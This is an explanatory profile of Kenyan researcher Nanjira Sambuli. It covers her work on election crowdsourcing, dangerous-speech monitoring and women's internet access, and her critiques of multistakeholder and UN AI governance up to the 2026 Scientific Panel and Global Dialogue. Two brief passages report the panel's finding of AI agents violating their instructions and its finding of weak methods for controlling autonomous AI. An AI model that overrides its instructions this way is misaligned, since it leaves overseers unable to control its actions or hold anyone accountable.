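# Nanjira Sambuli on inclusive global technology and AI governance

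## Who is Nanjira Sambuli, and where do her views come from?

Nanjira Sambuli is a Kenyan researcher and policy analyst. She writes about who makes the rules for digital technology, whom those rules leave out, and what governments do with the systems they buy. In July 2021 she joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute in Washington. Before that she worked on Kenyan elections, online hate speech and women's access to the internet, and served on a United Nations panel on digital cooperation.

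She holds a degree in actuarial science from the University of Nairobi, according to Wikiwand's *Nanjira Sambuli*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry. A 2014 conference biography, re:publica's *Nanjira Sambuli*, similarly describes her as a trained mathematician who had run online campaigns for UN agencies and pan-African groups.

Her biographies disagree about her present posts. The most recent one with a date is PMAC's *Nanjira Sambuli*, which a health conference in Bangkok used in January 2025. It lists her as a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, where she was previously a fellow, and as a board member of Development Gateway and the Digital Impact Alliance, which both work on data and technology for development. It also lists two past roles, a board seat at The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, and an advisory role on AI at the Carnegie Council, which is separate from the Endowment.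 An undated profile on the Endowment's site still lists both roles as current, but the dated biography is the better guide because institutional profiles easily go out of date. The Endowment's profile also lists her as a member of the Gender Advisory Board of the UN's science and technology commission, which the 2025 biography omits. According to the Ford Foundation's *Nanjira Sambuli*, she also helped organise a Kenyan campaign against all-male panels, and the BBC named her among its 100 women of 2019.

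### iHub and the 2013 election

iHub was a hub and shared workspace for Nairobi's technology community, and it had its own research group. Sambuli ran that group's work on governance and technology and later became its research lead.

In her early work there, Sambuli studied when election monitors can rely on reports that ordinary people send in by phone or post online. In *The 3 Vs Crowdsourcing Framework for Elections*, Sambuli, Crandall and colleagues (2013) used Kenya's March 2013 general election as their test case. They compared 2.6 million tweets about the election, 69% of them from inside Kenya, with citizens' reports to a monitoring site called Uchaguzi, stories from 15 news websites, and interviews with 85 people in three places where incidents had occurred.

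The team judged the method workable in Kenya, where mobile phones were common and people spoke up even when the press held back. But the people on a platform are a poor sample of the electorate. About 41% of Kenyans used the internet at the time, and only 5% were active on Facebook. So the team told organisers to work out in advance which voters would be missing because of poverty, sex, language or living in a rural area, and to collect reports face to face where too few people were connected.

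The guide describes how Kenya's finance minister invited the public to comment on the national budget over social media in 2011, and more than 300 people replied within three hours. Sambuli and her co-authors credited the government for asking, but could not tell how far the replies had affected the budget. Much of her later writing on global rule-making concerns the same gap between inviting people to take part and meaningful inclusion, which is participation that can change the agenda or the outcome.

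### Umati

The best-known iHub project she worked on was Umati (Swahili for "crowd"), which tracked hateful and dangerous speech on the Kenyan internet. It was a response to the violence that killed more than 1,000 people and drove over half a million from their homes after the December 2007 election. Many Kenyans believed text messages and websites had helped stir up the violence, but hardly anyone had kept a record of them.

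iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) credits Kagonya Awori with leading the project's first phase, which included monitoring the 2013 election and ended that May. It credits Sambuli with leading the second phase, which began in July, after the election. The two also wrote up the work together.

The project defined dangerous speech as speech with the potential to catalyse violence by one group against another, a definition by Susan Benesch, an American scholar who advised the project. Whether a statement qualifies depends on its words, the speaker's influence, the audience, the history between the groups and the medium. One warning sign is language that likens people to vermin or claims they are planning an attack. Sambuli and Awori explained in EISF's *Monitoring Online Dangerous Speech in Kenya* (2014) that up to eleven monitors read Facebook pages, tweets, blogs and newspaper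 comments by hand. The monitors covered English, Swahili, the slang called Sheng, Somali and the languages of Kenya's four largest ethnic groups.

For each statement a monitor gave two scores from one to three, one for how inflammatory the content was and one for how much influence the speaker had. The pair of scores decided the category:

| | Little influence (1) | Some influence (2) | A lot of influence (3) |
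|---|---|---|---|
| **Barely inflammatory (1)** | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| **Moderately inflammatory (2)** | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| **Extremely inflammatory (3)** | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

A call to kill, beat or forcibly evict people automatically scored three for content, which put it in the top category no matter who made it.

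About a quarter of the statements contained such a call. Sources put the total number of statements at over 7,000 (iHub's 2015 report), more than 6,600 (*Umati*, a later account by former staff, Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues, 2018) or 5,683 (*Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections*, Benesch, 2014). Most came from Facebook (83% by Benesch's figures, about 90% by iHub's) and under 5% from Twitter. The team attributed part of the difference to Kenyan Twitter users, who publicly ridiculed offenders until they retracted their statements or closed their accounts.

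The election was mostly peaceful. At least 13 people died in one serious outbreak of violence on the coast the night before the vote, but it did not spread. The many threats made online had not led to a repeat of the 2007 violence, and iHub concluded that online hate speech could not by itself predict violence and was better evidence of the tensions people already felt offline.

Between January and April 2013, the Umati team passed on imminent threats five times, and people on the ground responded. But churches, broadcasters and footballers were also promoting peace, the threat of prosecution at the International Criminal Court was another deterrent, and Benesch wrote that nobody could accurately measure what any one effort had contributed. iHub's staff also found calls for eviction filed under merely "offensive" speech, had to search the database again, and admitted to a large margin of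 error.

In the second phase, which Sambuli led, the team tried to automate the work with machine learning. Software could gather posts and pick out words aimed at a group, but it could not detect a threat that contained no offensive words. That took knowledge of local history, which iHub thought people living in the country understood best, so the team kept human monitors. They also helped groups in Nigeria, Ethiopia and elsewhere adapt the method to their own conditions.

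Sambuli drew a policy lesson from this in an article for DW Akademie, the training arm of a German broadcaster. Germany was then pressing social media companies to take down hate speech. Sambuli wondered how much insight was lost when companies removed posts before anyone outside had studied them. She accepted removal as one possible measure, but recommended monitoring and public counter-speech for the long run. Her argument is easier to accept for researchers than for the people under threat, who bear the harm of posts left online.

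### Women's Rights Online

She moved from iHub to the World Wide Web Foundation, which Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had set up. She was its digital equality advocacy manager by 2016 and a senior policy manager by 2019, working mainly on the Women's Rights Online programme.

The programme's main evidence was a survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI in ten countries. Web Foundation's *Women's Rights Online* (2015) covers nine of them because the data from the tenth, Egypt, came late. Interviewers questioned several thousand men and women door to door in slums and informal settlements in Nairobi, Kampala, Lagos, Yaoundé, Maputo, Bogotá, New Delhi, Jakarta and Manila. Sambuli's role was to take the results to policymakers. She presented them at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Research and policy advocacy tools for #womensrightsonline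 (Lightning Session)* (2016).

The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2015) reported that 37% of the women in the survey used the internet, compared with 59% of the men. In Kampala the figures were 21% and 61%, according to New Vision's *Gender equality goes online; women call for equal internet access*. The foundation's headline was that women were about 50% less likely to be online than men of the same age, schooling and income, which is a statistically adjusted figure. Without that adjustment, women were about 37% less likely to be online.

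Women were almost as likely as men to own a phone, so that was not the obstacle. They more often said they did not know how to use the internet or could not afford to. A gigabyte of data a month cost about a tenth of average income in these countries. Women with at least some secondary education were six times as likely to be online as those with less, after the researchers allowed for income. In New Delhi and Manila, where the women surveyed had more schooling than the men, the gender gap in internet use had closed, even though nearly two-thirds of the men there thought women should not be allowed to use the internet in public places.

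Inequality persisted online, where women were half as likely as men to speak out. Women already active in community life were three times as likely as other women to do so, though a survey of this kind cannot show whether activism leads women to speak out online or whether the same confidence lies behind both. The researchers left out rural areas because they wanted places with a signal.

The gap is smaller in more recent and much broader figures. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated that 65% of women and 70% of men worldwide were online in 2024. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimated in its *Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* that women in low- and middle-income countries were 14% less likely than men to use mobile internet. These estimates cover whole populations, so the difference between 37% and 14% doesn't show ten years of progress in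 the slums of Kampala.

Sambuli took the survey as support for her view that digital divides are tied to older inequalities and earlier waves of exclusion, which a cheap phone will not undo. She repeated this view in re:publica's *#rp19 speaker Nanjira Sambuli* (2019), an interview before a Berlin conference. When she joined Carnegie, Sambuli (2021) drew on it in *New Scholar Spotlight* to criticize stories about technology in which each new invention is about to fix an intractable problem for users who supposedly all live the same life. She asked what had become of the contact-tracing apps of 2020.

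### "In Tech We Trust?"

She makes that complaint most fully in "In Tech We Trust?", a 2023 essay in The Elephant, a Kenyan online magazine. The essay criticizes techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can fix social or political problems. She traces the idea through successive fashions in development work, from mobile phones to blockchain to AI, and into the pandemic, when governments came under new pressure to put their services online.

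She thinks the same optimism influenced hopes for multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and international organisations all take part in rule-making or consultation. Companies got a prominent role because they were building the technology. The main alternative is multilateral governance, in which states make the rules, usually through the United Nations or a treaty body. Either process may end in soft law, meaning principles, standards and codes that guide conduct but are not legally enforceable.

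The essay's main case comes from Kenya, Sambuli's home country. It is the Integrated Financial Management Information System (IFMIS), the software the government uses to manage public money. IFMIS reached ministries in 2003, five years after it was conceived, and later reached the counties. Kenya's Auditor General reviewed its performance from July 2010 to June 2014 and credited the government with linking ministries, counties and the central bank.

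Sambuli recounts other serious problems that the audit found. Officials who oversee public money, including the Controller of Budget and the Auditor General, had hardly taken part in running the project. Nobody had assessed its risks, and it breached the 2012 public finance law. The government had spent about 200 million Kenyan shillings on computers and other equipment for the counties without first finding out what users needed. The equipment register was incomplete and did not show who was using the system. Data was unencrypted, passwords never expired, some users had duplicate accounts, and the process for approving new ones was weak.

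Sambuli argues that these omissions opened the way to a scandal at the National Youth Service, a state programme that the government had relaunched to give young people training and work. She puts the missing money at up to 1.4 billion shillings. The press followed the sums and the arrests, but she dwells more on small suppliers who were still waiting for payment years later, and on young Kenyans who watched a scheme in their name being used for looting. She suspects that this contributed to young voters' apathy in 2022, but cites no polling.

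She then distinguishes between two meanings of "e-government". Governing *with* technology means using software to pay suppliers, issue identity documents or run elections. The governing *of* technology covers who buys a system, who may log in, who checks the records and who is held responsible when money disappears. Governments advertise the first, while the second usually gets attention only after a scandal. Kenya's 2004 e-government strategy relied on training to give officials the skills and attitudes they would need, but training does little to reduce an official's motive to steal.

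She makes the same point about social media, which people came to depend on without control over how it was governed. Kenyan bloggers and early Twitter users trusted the platforms with their political discussions, and many young people came to earn a living on them. But a company could wipe out someone's income by changing an algorithm, and it answered to no Kenyan law. She answers the question in her title with "It depends", by which she means it depends on the people and institutions around the system. If officials are set on looting, she writes, "No technology, however well designed, can bypass that."

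IFMIS is a good counterexample to the view that computerising a treasury is enough to prevent corruption. It cannot show how often such projects fail, or whether Kenya would have lost less with paper ledgers, since the essay doesn't compare IFMIS with what came before. Sambuli also doesn't trace a stolen payment to a particular gap in the controls. The audit shows that the gaps made theft possible, and she infers that they led to it. A more serious problem for her argument is that, by the auditors' account, IFMIS was not well designed. Competent engineers can fix faults like duplicate accounts and passwords that never expire, so the case is weaker evidence than she wants of what happens when a bad government uses good technology.

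The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in India. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) worked with the state of Bihar to change how money reached a public employment scheme. Local offices drew funds electronically against documented spending, instead of receiving advances through several layers of officials. Recorded spending fell, but households reported no loss of work or wages, which suggests that much of the difference had been going to people who did no work. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) tested biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh. Payments came faster and less money was lost to leakage, with no sign that people lost access to the scheme.

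So technology can cut theft even where many officials would like to steal, and Sambuli's sentence about what no technology can bypass is too strong if she means it literally. But besides installing software, the Bihar reform took layers of officials out of the chain and changed what officials had to document before money moved. Those are the kind of governance decisions that Sambuli says Kenya neglected.

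## What did she help the United Nations propose, and what came of it?

While she was at the Web Foundation, Sambuli served on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the panel in July 2018 and asked it how governments, companies, civil society, universities and engineers could work together better. The panel used "digital cooperation" to mean joint work on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology.

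The United Nations noted in 2020 that the 20 members served in a personal capacity, so they did not formally represent employers or governments. The co-chairs were Melinda Gates, the American philanthropist, and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Other members included Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at Google. Three members were African: Sambuli, Botswana's trade minister Bogolo Kenewendo, and Akaliza Keza Ntwari, who promoted technology careers for girls in Rwanda. The donors included the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation.

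The panel and its staff consulted more than 4,000 people over nine months, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*. These people came from 104 states, 203 companies, 188 think tanks and academic institutions, 125 civil society organisations and other bodies. Panel members also visited technology hubs in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley. The consultation was wide, but these figures don't show whose comments changed the report.

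The choice of co-chairs can be criticised because Gates's fortune came from Microsoft and Ma's from Alibaba, and new rules would affect both companies. Serving in a personal capacity doesn't remove a financial interest. But the panel could only advise, and its members included ministers and campaigners as well as people from industry. It also asked for audits of AI systems, which companies might well have preferred to avoid. It was gentler about social media, asking companies to work with governments, civil society and human rights experts to understand and respond to concerns.

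### *The Age of Digital Interdependence*

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. It made five groups of recommendations, the most ambitious of which dealt with inclusion. The panel recommended that by 2030 every adult should have affordable access to digital networks and to financial and health services that run on them. It also wanted policies to support women and marginalised groups, ways to measure digital inclusion, and alliances to share "digital public goods", such as open software and data that anyone may reuse.

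In its second group of recommendations, the panel proposed regional and global help desks for governments and others struggling with the effects of technology. The third group covered human rights, including a UN review of how existing rights apply to new technologies. In the fourth, the panel called for a global commitment on digital trust and security. In the last, it asked Guterres to consult on new arrangements for cooperation and to mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation".

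The panel addressed AI in its recommendations on human rights. It wanted designers to build autonomous intelligent systems so that people could explain the systems' decisions and humans would be accountable for their use. An explanation gives someone who has lost a loan or a benefit something to contest, and human accountability stops an official from blaming the software. The panel also recommended audits and certification against engineering and ethical standards, but left the standards themselves to later work. It opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

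On the machinery of cooperation, the panel put forward three designs and did not choose between them.

"Internet Governance Forum Plus" would have extended an annual UN meeting that has been open to anyone since 2006 but makes no binding decisions. Someone who saw a gap in the rules could take it to a "policy incubator". The incubator would check whether existing norms covered the problem and, if they did not, bring interested parties together to draft a proposal. The draft would go to governments or other bodies with the power to adopt it. A "cooperation accelerator" would connect institutions already working on the same issue, and a help desk would handle requests for advice.

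Under "Distributed Co-Governance", or COGOV, people with a stake in a problem would form their own network and write voluntary norms, much as engineers write internet standards. Governments could later turn these norms into law. Because the design separates writing norms from enforcing them, it is quick to start, but it favours whoever can afford to send staff to the networks.

The "Digital Commons" design was inspired by how countries handle shared domains such as outer space. The work would have several tracks, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or another forum. Participants in each track would develop guidelines from practical experience and compare results at an annual meeting. A small UN secretariat would coordinate the work.

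All three designs would mainly have produced soft law, and states would still have decided what to make binding. The members acknowledged in the report that they did not agree on everything. They did not attribute passages to individuals, so readers cannot tell from the text which proposals Sambuli argued for.

### Her own account

Her opinions are clearer in *It Is Our Task to Ensure That Human Rights and Values Drive Digital Technologies* (Voßmeyer, 2020), an interview that the Robert Bosch Stiftung published eight months later. The foundation had helped pay for the panel, and the questions were friendly.

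Asked why the UN should take the lead, Sambuli pointed to its global reach and its work on peace, development and human rights. Above all, it could bring governments into discussions that other sectors were already having. She called the UN the "motherboard of global governance", which the other parts could plug into. She argued that governments and the bodies that answer to them had to take part, "and not just when trouble has brewed", because some technology companies had grown richer than some countries and nobody had elected them.

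This is a good argument against leaving the rules to companies, but a weaker one for leaving them to the UN, where a government speaks for its people whether or not they freely elected it. It is also awkward for the panel itself, since nobody had elected its members either.

She thought the world could miss the 2030 access target at the current pace. She put some of her hope in community-owned networks, which people in parts of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the United States were building because they were tired of waiting for governments and companies. She wanted governments to remove rules that made these networks more expensive to run, and outside organisations to design projects with communities instead of arriving with a finished plan. The interview supports using these networks to fill gaps, but she gave no figures for how many people they reach or how many of the networks survive,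 so it doesn't show whether they could connect a whole country.

Her most concrete example was credit scoring. Lenders increasingly use data from people's digital payments to infer whether they are creditworthy. A market trader who deals in cash may repay every debt on time and still leave almost no data, so a scoring system can misjudge her. Sambuli worried that people outside digital finance would not fit the measures that decide who gets access to it. Her example is a useful caution about the panel's own goal of digital financial services for every adult, because once most people have joined, lenders may start to treat having no record as a bad sign. But a trader with no bank history and no collateral may have had no chance of a formal loan before, and a record of phone payments could be the first evidence she can show a lender.

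### From the report to the Global Digital Compact

The panel disbanded after it reported. Guterres based his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of June 2020 on its work, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. His proposal to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum and give it a high-level leadership body came closest to the first of the three designs. He also promised a technology envoy and an advisory body on AI. The envoy he appointed in 2022, Amandeep Singh Gill, had been one of the two executive directors of the panel's secretariat.

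The anniversary commitment took longer. In 2020 member states pledged to improve digital cooperation, and Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. States adopted the Compact, which is not legally binding, in September 2024. Its five objectives are to close digital divides, widen the benefits of the digital economy, keep the online world safe and respectful of human rights, improve the governance of data, and strengthen the international governance of AI.

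In July 2024, a group of internet engineers including Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of Sambuli's old employer, warned in an open letter that the Compact would be largely the work of governments. The UN had, however, consulted for a long time before the negotiations. The *Report on the Global Digital Compact- Africa Consultations* records a two-day consultation in Nairobi in December 2022. *Towards an Inclusive Digital Future*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, also describes a process that engaged companies, civil society and academics. Zambia's ambassador led the negotiations jointly with Sweden's. But the criticism holds for the last stage, when states settled the wording and outside participants most needed influence if their inclusion was to be meaningful.

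Another criticism is that the Compact relies partly on "blended" finance, public funds that draw in private investment, to connect people who are still offline. Companies have little reason to build where customers are few and poor, and the Web Foundation's survey had already found that many women with a phone could not afford data. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written jointly by five civil society coalitions, reports that about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, were still offline in 2026. Defenders can point out that commercial operators connected most of the people who are online today, and that public money can pay for what companies won't. The Compact also encourages local network initiatives, which resemble the community networks Sambuli recommended, but there is no evidence that the clause came from her.

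She has no known statements on the Compact or the two AI bodies it called for. Her main writings date from 2020 to 2023, before states adopted the Compact and the UN set up the bodies.

### The Scientific Panel

The two bodies are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states and others discuss policy. The United Nations traces the Scientific Panel to a commitment in the Compact, but the idea came more directly from the AI advisory body that Guterres had promised in the Roadmap and finally set up in 2023. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the Scientific Panel came directly from a recommendation by a high-level body of this kind. Sambuli's panel therefore led to the new institutions only through several intermediate steps, and did not design them.

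The General Assembly established both by consensus in August 2025. But the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that when the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance.

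The American position is the most direct challenge to Sambuli's case for the UN as convener. The lopsided vote only partly overcomes that challenge, because more than a third of member states did not vote and much of the technology is built in the United States, which objected.

Guterres had put the 40 names forward. They came from more than 2,600 candidates whom three UN bodies had reviewed, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Neither comes from a technology company, though the United Nations' *Panel Members* list includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

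Eight members are from African states: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. They make up 20% of the panel, compared with 15% of the panel Sambuli sat on. That 20% is close to Africa's share of the world's population but well below its 28% share of UN member states.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found that only three of the panel's eight African members were based in Africa, while nine members of the whole panel were based in the United States. He did not think this made the others less African, and saw value in the experience of people who had moved. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who also founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. He told AI4D (2026), a network of African research labs, that he would press for assessments centred on life in developing countries. Still, researchers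 who live abroad don't deal every day with the electricity, universities and ministries of the country the UN lists them under.

The Scientific Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it cannot inspect a company or tell a government what law to pass. It publishes an annual report, may write shorter briefs on urgent issues, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations. Its work does not cover military AI.

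Its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. The members estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. The members also warned that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefits without data, skills and institutions.

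These findings show that the 2019 recommendations on AI are far from practical. Audits do little for a government that has nobody able to carry them out and no right to see the system. The Scientific Panel also found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, so human accountability has become harder too. A government can still hold a company responsible for what such a system does, but only after people have been harmed.

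### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations came from 163 countries, and the next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at over 3,000, with more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. The first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and the next will come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, so none of the four countries is African.

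The Dialogue exists to exchange experience and find common approaches, and it produced a summary by the co-chairs instead of an agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging. The first is that AI holds promise if countries build the capacity to use it well. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who benefits, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone.

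Few governments would dispute the four points, so they are a thin result for so large a meeting. IISD reported that Guterres had named "red lines" among his priorities for the Dialogue, and the civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoriums on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. None of the four points contains a ban. But a first meeting of 163 delegations was unlikely to agree on one, and governments that rarely get into smaller meetings on AI could at least put their priorities on record.

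The coalitions also complained about participation. They welcomed the Dialogue as a start, but wrote that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for earlier notice to speakers and for visa help for people from the Global South (roughly, lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). Visas may matter more next time, because African participants will need one from the United States, whose government called the Dialogue an overreach.

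## Why does she think AI rules are made by too few?

Sambuli made complaints similar to those of the civil society coalitions five years before the Geneva meeting, in a short Carnegie Council article, *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021). She argues that multistakeholder forums still fall short of meaningful inclusion, for reasons that inviting people to take part does not fix.

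She grants that the model has often worked for technical standards, as it did for internet engineers, whose aims were narrow. People then borrowed it for questions of ethics, rights and development, where participants have rival political ideas and may not agree on what a good result is.

### The five challenges

Sambuli first argues that organisers can invite someone from every stakeholder group and still end up with people who think alike. She writes that supposedly global initiatives often include only Western countries, and typically leave out China and poorer countries. Big technology firms take the company seats, though a smaller firm may know a particular market better. Large international charities with offices in capital cities take the civil society seats, while local groups that see the effects first-hand are left out.

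The Global Partnership on AI fits her description well, though she names no initiative here. It began in June 2020 with 15 countries and had 19 by the end of that year. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor in Paris who co-chaired one of its working groups, described it at a March 2021 conference session transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021). The ten working-group chairs he listed came from Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea. To join, a country had to accept AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already written.

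Taking part also requires money and staff time. Sambuli cites about 600 soft law mechanisms in technology governance, many of them billed as multistakeholder, and says that just choosing among them can be a full-time job. The problem has lasted. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, introduced a map in *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) to help human rights groups decide where to spend their limited time, and updated it in February 2026. But the figure of 600 probably overstates the burden, since soft law includes finished codes and lists of principles, which have no meetings to attend. Sambuli doesn't estimate how many live consultations a group in Nairobi must follow to protect its interests, which would be a more useful figure.

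Sambuli is also concerned about who funds the forums where rules are discussed. Whoever convenes a forum defines the problem and decides whom to ask, and whoever pays influences both. If a company funds the governments and charities that take part alongside it, they are unlikely to go far against its interests, so a group that looks diverse may include several people arguing for the same position. This is plausible, but Sambuli presents it as a hypothetical and names no forum where it happened.

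Many forums also never make clear whether they only advise or also make decisions. Her example is the Internet Governance Forum, which she says is widely seen as a talking shop. If a forum cannot enforce anything, powerful governments and companies can take an issue to whichever body suits them, or settle it somewhere more exclusive, such as Davos. Poorer participants may then have spent their travel budget on the meeting with the least influence.

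Weak forums may, however, be the only ones that powerful states will accept. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had led talks on autonomous weapons and later became the UN technology envoy, made this case in April 2021 in the Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021). He expected competition among a growing number of digital powers to make treaties hard to agree. He preferred to start with principles, get states to accept that existing law applies, and add more specific norms over time. If he is right, a weak forum can be the first stage of something stronger, but that stage can last a long time, since the Internet Governance Forum had already been meeting for 15 years by then.

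The last challenge Sambuli raises is that it is unclear how these forums relate to multilateral governance. Many countries that the forums leave out would rather negotiate among states. These countries may consider the results more legitimate, and their diplomats already know the procedures, which saves money. Companies and charities can also claim to represent people, she writes, because companies depend on their customers and charities on their donors. But only states have the authority to put rules into effect and enforce them.

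She concludes that both models have a role. Her reasoning suggests that this is because talks among states give poorer countries a formal voice and can end in enforceable rules, while open forums can bring in people whom a government ignores. She calls fitting the two together "the challenge". She does not explain in the article what should happen if companies and campaigners agree on a ban and governments reject it, who should choose civil society's representatives, or whether governments must answer the objections they overrule.

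Fixing one of the problems Sambuli identifies can also make another worse. Inviting more small groups raises the total cost of taking part, and giving a forum real power to decide gives companies more reason to fund it.

### The 2021 Congress

Sambuli had worked through some of these questions that spring as co-chair of the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which had no authority to legislate. Her co-chair was Michael Møller, a Danish former UN under-secretary-general. Wendell Wallach, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council, and Jim Clark, founder of the World Technology Network, had planned a large meeting in Prague for April 2020, but the pandemic reduced it to two online sessions, on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

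She said fairly little about this in her own voice. In March she asked for attention to "whose experiences and worldviews" shape AI governance, and said people get left out based on geography, sector, gender and age. She called the multistakeholder approach promising both then and in September, so the five challenges are criticisms from someone who supports it.

Sambuli asked sharper questions in April. Cordel Green, who ran Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, wanted young people at the centre of governance. She replied that in her experience this usually meant "having them in the room but not at the decision-making table". Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. She asked him what powers it would have and who would hold them. He listed the groups it should include and insisted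 that governments be among them, but did not say who would make the final decisions.

She closed that panel by describing its subject as "governance that goes beyond governments but is enforced by governments". This is the closest she came to explaining how the two models fit together. Her description gives enforcement to states but leaves open who writes the rules.

Other speakers made arguments that a reader could easily mistake for Sambuli's. Wallach criticised "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful decide who speaks for everyone else. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, said that the language of proceedings and the cost of sustained attendance favour participants with the most resources. Sambuli made a similar point about cost five months later, so critics already agreed on that part of her list. Wallach also acknowledged that speakers at the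 Congress had mentioned the needs of younger generations although nobody there represented them.

### Her statements on AI risk and regulation

Sambuli has said much less about the dangers of AI than about who governs it. One of her few direct statements about the dangers is an undated answer for an expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review. The organisers asked whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, and she neither agreed nor disagreed.

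She first asked how AI risk differs markedly from other digital risks. She wrote that big companies were the most likely to have the capacity to manage it, while the small firms that make up most organisations in many economies may have no risk team and no money to hire outside help. These firms may worry first about cybersecurity and data protection, and their existing checks might already catch some AI problems without labelling them as such.

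In her answer, she was reluctant to treat AI as a separate category of risk and looked first at who could afford to manage it. The answer does not show that she thinks advanced AI is safe, because the question was about company practice and she did not discuss whether people could lose control of a highly capable system.

The Scientific Panel's evidence of AI agents violating their instructions points to one difference of the kind Sambuli asked about. Payroll software can contain errors, but it does not choose how to finish a task. That difference makes it harder for her to doubt that AI is different. It also makes her point about small firms more urgent, because a business can buy an agent without having anyone who can supervise it.

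Others in Africa share her priorities. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center* quotes an unnamed participant in a discussion of African AI policy, who said that AI safety there might give less prominence to frontier models, the most capable systems, than it does in the West. That is reasonable for a ministry with few staff, but it offers no protection if a frontier model built elsewhere causes harm across borders.

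In 2024, Sambuli questioned whether African governments were listening to people at home or following global norms such as the "Brussels Effect", according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Summary Africa Forum Regulatory Roundtable Data Sandboxes and AI* (2024). The term refers to European Union rules spreading beyond Europe as companies adopt them worldwide and other governments copy them. A country can therefore pass its own AI law while its citizens have little influence on the contents. But copying also saves a small state drafting costs, and its companies face fewer conflicting rules abroad.

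She also spoke at Harvard on 17 April 2024 on a panel about how the US, Europe and China compete to influence AI regulation, according to Georgetown Law's *The Global South, Geopolitics, and the U.S., Europe, and China's Competition* (2024). The Berkman Klein Center's *Global South, Geopolitics, and U.S, Europe, and China's Competition* lists questions for the panel, including what holds back African participation and how African states could negotiate better terms. There is no known record of her answers.

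Her latest known talk on AI is the TED talk *What ancestral intelligence can teach us about AI* (2026). TED released it as a podcast on 4 February 2026, but They Say I Blog's *AI for all* (2026) dates the talk to April 2025. In it, she uses the proverb that when elephants fight, it is the grass that suffers. The elephants are the states and companies competing over AI, and the grass is the people and places they harm. She proposes an alternative called "ubuntech", after *ubuntu*, an African philosophy that defines people by their relationships with others.

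Her examples include Inkuba, a small African language model with 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), according to Summify's machine-written summary *What Ancestral Intelligence Can Teach Us About AI*. She also praises Masakhane, a network of people in 30 countries who work on software for African languages and count every kind of contributor as an author. These projects let people take part by building, without an invitation. They do less for the problem she described in 2021, because a team that builds a good translation tool still has no vote when a foreign legislature or standards body makes rules for it.

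### Applying the challenges to a new commission

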